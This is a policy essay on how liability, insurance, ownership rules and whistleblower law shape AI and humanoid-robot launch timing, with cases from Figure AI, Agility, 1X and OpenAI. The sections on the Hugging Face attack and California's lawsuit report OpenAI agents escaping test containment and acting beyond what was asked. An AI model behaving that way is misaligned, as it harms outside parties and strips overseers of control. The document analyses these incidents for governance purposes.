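Outsiders rarely see how a robot maker weighs safety against its launch date. One disputed account comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a California company developing humanoids for workplaces and homes. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

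The complaint says Gruendel warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull. It also says a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, an article about the complaint, also reports an allegation that Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop.

Gruendel says he presented a safety plan to two potential investors and that it helped secure their money. He alleges that Figure then "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed (VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*). The September 2025 round valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025).

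Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and plans to fight the case in court, according to The Rundown Robotics. These reports date from soon after he sued, before any trial, and his allegations remain unproven. A company can also have good reasons to change a safety plan, such as a redesign of the robot.

If Gruendel is right, the investors cared enough about safety to ask for a plan but lost much of their influence once they had paid. They could have kept more of it by paying in stages, with some of the money due only after an independent laboratory certified the emergency stop.

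### Announced targets and actual deliveries

Makers' targets are a poor guide to how many robots are at work. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records, joined the Nasdaq on November 5 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies compares its plans with its filings. The Norwegian-American company 1X aimed to have its NEO robot in American homes by the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month (Mielnik 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

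| Maker | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | A plant for up to 10,000 robots a year, and up to 25 customer sites by the end of 2027 | Nine committed sites, about 10 of its newest robots built, and revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year |
| 1X | NEO in American homes by the end of 2026 | On sale, but with a remote operator controlling it |

Agility's best-documented customer is the logistics company GXO. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, and its robots have moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia since 2024. Agility reports that they are about 98% accurate while on task. If that is the share of totes handled correctly, about 2,000 attempts went wrong. GXO plans to use the robots at two more sites in 2027, although its chief executive says they have not yet paid for themselves and expects that to take a couple of years.

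Agility also advertises more than $300 million in committed orders, all from one customer with ties to the company. The customer would rent 1,000 robots over three years if Agility meets certain milestones. At full capacity, the plant could build that many in about five weeks. The contract includes warrants, or rights to buy shares, that take effect as the robots are deployed, so the customer has a financial reason to deploy them quickly, whether or not they do the work well.

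The whole industry may also fall short of its forecasts. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, so companies would have to ship more than twice as many in the second half to reach the projection.

In workplaces, professional buyers slow the deployment of humanoids. GXO has agreements with two robot makers and has tested a third company's humanoid on more than 50 tasks, so it can compare the robots and refuse to expand their use. A family that puts down a $200 deposit for NEO has little to go on except videos. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's hands as impressive hardware that still needs reliable autonomy to do everyday chores.

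For now, a person makes up for that. Computerra, a Russian technology magazine, reported in October that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO. The operator's role is similar to a safety driver's in a test car, but a lost internet connection could leave the robot without help, and the operator is a stranger who can see into the home. The company could later use an update to hand more of the work to software. The robot would look the same to the family, but its safety would depend more on the software and less on the operator.

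### From the factory to the home

A cautious sequence would give people without training, and especially children, access to the robots last.

| Step | Where the robot works | Evidence needed before the next step | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fenced area in a factory or warehouse | How often it falls, and whether it can lower itself safely when a part fails | Maker and employer |
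| 2 | Among trained workers, without a fence | Injuries and near misses, and whether it notices people behind boxes or in poor light | Employer, with an independent safety assessment |
| 3 | Shops, hotels and hospitals, with staff nearby | How it behaves around children, frail people and people who don't follow instructions | Independent assessor and a public regulator |
| 4 | Private homes, with a remote operator | How often the operator steps in, falls on stairs, and resistance to hacking | Public regulator |
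| 5 | Private homes, without an operator | A continuing record of falls and injuries, with the power to order a recall | Public regulator |

The first step can produce some evidence quickly. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30,000 hours without a fall to show with 95% confidence that its robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would reach that in 19 days. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours, but hours on a level warehouse floor provide little evidence about falls on stairs.

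That fall rate would also be too high for homes. If 10,000 families each used a robot for four hours a day, the robots would fall about four times a day in total. If a child was within reach in one fall out of 20, a robot would fall near a child about every five days. A maker would have to reduce the number of falls, make each one much less harmful, or keep the robot away from children. It would also need to check each software update, for example by repeating a fixed set of fall and collision tests, then trying the new version on a few robots before sending it to the rest.

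The order need not be the same for every robot. A light, soft machine with a remote operator may be safer in a home than a heavy one is in an unfenced warehouse, and years of moving totes won't teach a robot how to act around a toddler. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, has noted that language models learned from the equivalent of 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids covers about one year. Some careful use in homes would help fill that gap. A regulator could let a light, remotely operated robot start at the fourth step, but limit the number of homes and require the operator to watch at all times.

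Delaying humanoids does little harm while they can do so little, but it will do more once they can help frail people live at home or take over work that injures people. Experts disagree about when that will be. Goldberg told KQED that robots able to do practical tasks are at least 10 years away. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years, though three years ago he would have said "probably not in my lifetime". If Tan is right, American lawmakers have only a few years to give a regulator the power to approve unsupervised home robots before they go on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't have that power today.

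## Can liability, insurance or company ownership change the incentive to rush?

A company can sell a home robot in the United States without getting safety approval first, but people injured by the robot can sue. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test for longer, although it still chooses the launch date. Insurers can charge the company for the risk before anyone gets hurt, and ownership rules can give the final decision to people who gain less from an early launch. For frontier models, the main tool in use is tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "America's current default governance mechanism".

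### How much of the harm would a company have to pay?

In the earlier two-company game, a company that releases early causes 5 units of harm to outsiders and pays for none of it. Suppose the law makes it pay for a share, h, of that harm. If its rival waits, the company earns 10 − 5h by releasing early and 7 by waiting, so waiting is better once h exceeds 0.6. If its rival releases early, the company earns 6 − 5h by also releasing early and 2 by waiting, so waiting is better once h exceeds 0.8.

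Above 0.8, each company waits regardless of what it expects the other to do. Between 0.6 and 0.8, each waits only if it is confident that the other will too, so liability would have to be combined with a credible agreement. Below 0.6, both release early.

A real company's expected share depends on three things:

h = chance that victims win × share of damages the company can pay × present value of a later payment

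Suppose victims win 60% of the time, the company can pay 90% of the damages, and judgment comes after five years. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, it values the payment at 62% of an immediate one. Then h is about 0.33, and the company releases early. Courts would have to award about 2.4 times the harm to push h above 0.8, assuming the company could still pay 90% of the larger sum. Interest on the award would offset some of the discounting.

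Victims often lose lawsuits because they can't prove what caused the harm. A hospital hit by AI-written malware may never learn which model wrote it. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes a harder case, in which a developer publishes a model that helps others catch up and the leading companies rush their next products in response. If one of those products injures someone, the victim can't plausibly sue the developer that set off the rush, so liability doesn't cover some of the harm that racing causes.

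Judgments can also take far longer than five years, long enough for an AI company to release dozens of models. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, but the Supreme Court did not decide the punitive damages until 2008, when it cut them from $2.5 billion to about $500 million.

A company worth $100 billion could cover at most a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest harms. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan adds that a large pending claim might even make a developer go faster. A developer that expects the judgment to bankrupt it has little to lose from a risky launch that might earn enough to save it.

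### Carelessness or danger?

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American injury cases, a victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In the two-company game, this rule would make a company wait only if courts considered the extra year of testing part of reasonable care.

Weil doubts that courts would look at the decision so broadly. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran the industry's usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

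Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. A developer would then have to compare the full expected harm of releasing now with that of releasing later. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model strict liability bill. Victims could sue within six years of discovering an injury, and companies couldn't use contracts to make customers give up the right to sue.

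Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence because it can account for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds software flaws might enable a few attacks and help defenders prevent many more. Strict liability would make its developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for the ones prevented, so the developer might hold back a model that would make people safer overall. Weil answers that governments should subsidize such benefits directly. That would work in principle, but the subsidy would have to reach the right developers in time to affect their decisions.

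Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, a jury could infer carelessness from that behavior alone. This would suit cases where agents break into outside systems. Negligence also covers harm from a company's internal use of a model, which product liability generally doesn't.

Negligence suits can reveal how a company chose its launch date, because the victim's lawyers have to look for carelessness. Under strict liability, they would have less reason to look. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o to beat Google by one day. According to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarizes, OpenAI cut planned safety evaluation from months to a week. These allegations are unproven.

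But any kind of liability can discourage a company from studying its own products, since a worrying internal report may become the best evidence against it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the damages for developers that failed to look for harm or disclose it, and penalize those that caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used. But Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability would fully correct these incentives, and wants outside experts or officials to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

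### Paying for a near miss

Weil's solution for catastrophes too large to compensate is to charge companies when something smaller goes wrong. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is

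0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The proposal faces serious legal obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Legislatures could change that rule, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. A ninefold limit would allow $90 million.

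A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies, fairly, that regulators have the same problem when they decide how strict to be, and have to guess before the system has failed. But if one jury put the risk at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the punitive damages would differ a hundredfold, and companies would find it hard to plan around such awards.

Near misses also have to be much more common than catastrophes. If a company can pay $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit is $100 billion. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a large one less likely.

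The July attack on Hugging Face resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, because the agents did something nobody had asked for and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI would therefore pay very little in ordinary compensation, but damages based on what similar agents might do next could be enormous.

In April 2026, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would do the reverse. SB 3444 would protect a frontier developer from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, saying the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses.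 Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In the two-company game, such a law would bring h close to zero for the worst accidents.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

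The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it had strict controls. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

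OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. The company also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

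Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, and repay money that people and organizations lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total would depend much more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every user who relied on a misleading safety promise, a million users would bring that to $2.5 billion.

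Taking away the profits from an early release could deter rushing even where the harm is small or hard to measure. In the two-company game, a company gains 3 by releasing early if its rival waits and 4 if its rival also releases early, so a company sure to lose that gain would have no reason to rush. But a court would struggle to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing a model in a poorly secured environment instead of spending another month on containment.

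The order requiring OpenAI to change its practices could matter most, because it could prevent the next attack. Most lawsuits change behavior only through the threat of payment, but in this case a judge could require OpenAI to improve containment before resuming certain tests. Unless Bonta wins a temporary order early, however, the company may have replaced the models involved several times before the trial ends.

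The case is one of a growing number. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states announced suits against OpenAI on October 14 over ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children. Together, such cases could cost OpenAI more than any one of them, and they give its rivals a reason to reconsider their own risks.

### Europe treats software as a product

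The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a person's device or online. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but they don't have to show that its maker was careless.

The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. Makers also remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates, including updates that give a robot or agent more autonomy.

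A company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Skipping tests doesn't help the company, because the standard is what anyone could have known. But the defense might protect developers from liability for the unfamiliar failures that worry AI researchers most.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. As a company, Hugging Face couldn't have used it to sue OpenAI. The directive gives companies a stronger reason to test a household robot or chatbot before selling it in Europe, but it hardly affects how they use an unreleased model internally.

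### Can insurers price the risk?

Unlike liability payments, insurance premiums are due before anyone is injured. Suppose an insurer thinks that releasing an agent now carries a 4% chance of a $500 million claim, and that another year of testing would cut the chance to 1%. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $20 million now or $5 million after the tests. The $15 million saving would persuade a company to wait if it expected to earn an extra $10 million from launching early, but not if it expected an extra $100 million.

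Insurance can change the incentive to rush only if the company would otherwise have to pay for the harm it causes. Weil and Arnold (2025) comment in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance gives companies a reason to measure risk more accurately but probably won't work without liability. A developer protected from liability by a law like the Illinois bill would have little reason to insure against a catastrophe.

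Weil would require developers to carry insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer willing to cover it or raised enough money from investors to insure itself. As with a permit, the company would no longer decide alone whether to launch, but private insurers would make the judgment instead of a regulator.

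Insurers know how often houses burn down, but they have few records of harm from AI agents. If an insurer knew only that the chance of a $1 billion claim was between 0.1% and 5%, a fair premium could be from $1 million to $50 million. Thousands of customers may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Companies can still launch without cover if insurance is optional, but if it is compulsory, such exclusions could keep a product off the market even when its benefits outweighed its risks.

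Capping liability is one way to keep insurers in the market. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for American nuclear power, requiring operators to buy insurance but limiting how much they could owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers, who would be strictly liable up to a cap, while no one else could be sued for the same accident. The cap would let insurers calculate their largest possible loss, and the paper argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), would limit this approach to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

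Weil objects that officials know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for very capable AI. A cap also leaves the public with the losses above it, which a developer most needs to take seriously. The best argument for a cap is that a $10 billion policy insurers will sell does more than an unlimited duty no company could meet.

More cover can also make products more expensive without making them much safer. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have. A family with health insurance might pay for similar cover again through the price of its robot, and would be worse off if the rule prevented few injuries.

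### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI?

If a company's owners already care about outsiders, no court has to make the company take them into account. In the two-company game, owners who counted more than 80% of the harm to others as their own loss would wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures that are supposed to keep investors from having the final say.

According to Fortune, Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. Under October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, the foundation's safety and security committee can also require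 changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow the release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body that chooses most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Direct power to stop a release | None reported for the trust, which acts mainly through the board | Yes, through the foundation's safety committee |
| Protection from investors | Trustees can't directly own shares, and the founders control most other votes | The foundation controls the board |
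| Main weakness | The founders also run the company | Most foundation directors also sat on the company's board when it restructured |

The founders' control protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but it doesn't stop the founders themselves from rushing. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal gain from rushing, and they can give it away without losing their vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow amendments to it.

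OpenAI's committee has the clearer power over a launch, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has used that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays. He wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but it isn't clear whether the committee made that decision. Amodei announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, and the trust isn't publicly known to have required it. Neither body is known to have delayed a product against management's wishes.

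An earlier crisis at OpenAI showed how hard that might be. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the company's employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A committee that blocked an important launch could face the same pressure.

Ownership rules can take effect before any harm occurs, and they can cover internal use as well as public launches. But they depend on the judgment of a few people, which outsiders can't check if the decisions stay secret. Both companies could publish how often their oversight bodies have asked for a delay and whether management agreed, without revealing technical details.

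### Who will report the pressure to ship?

Employees are often the only people who know that managers have cut a safety review short to meet a deadline. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees. A frontier developer can't punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on the reports at least every three months.

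Whistleblower protection may not extend to an engineer outside the safety team, or to someone worried about harm too small to count as a catastrophe. The law sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not protect someone who reports that a test was cut from two months to one week, which is usually legal.

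Safety warnings often become public too late to affect a launch. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened when the press revealed that OpenAI had dismissed safety warnings, and Figure AI's former safety chief sued after the company fired him. Lawmakers could protect any employee or contractor who reports that a company is breaking its own published safety rules to meet a deadline. The report would also need to reach someone who can act before the launch, such as an embedded evaluator or an agency with the power to delay it. California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but the law doesn't let the state delay a release, so a warning may end up as evidence in a lawsuit after the harm has happened.
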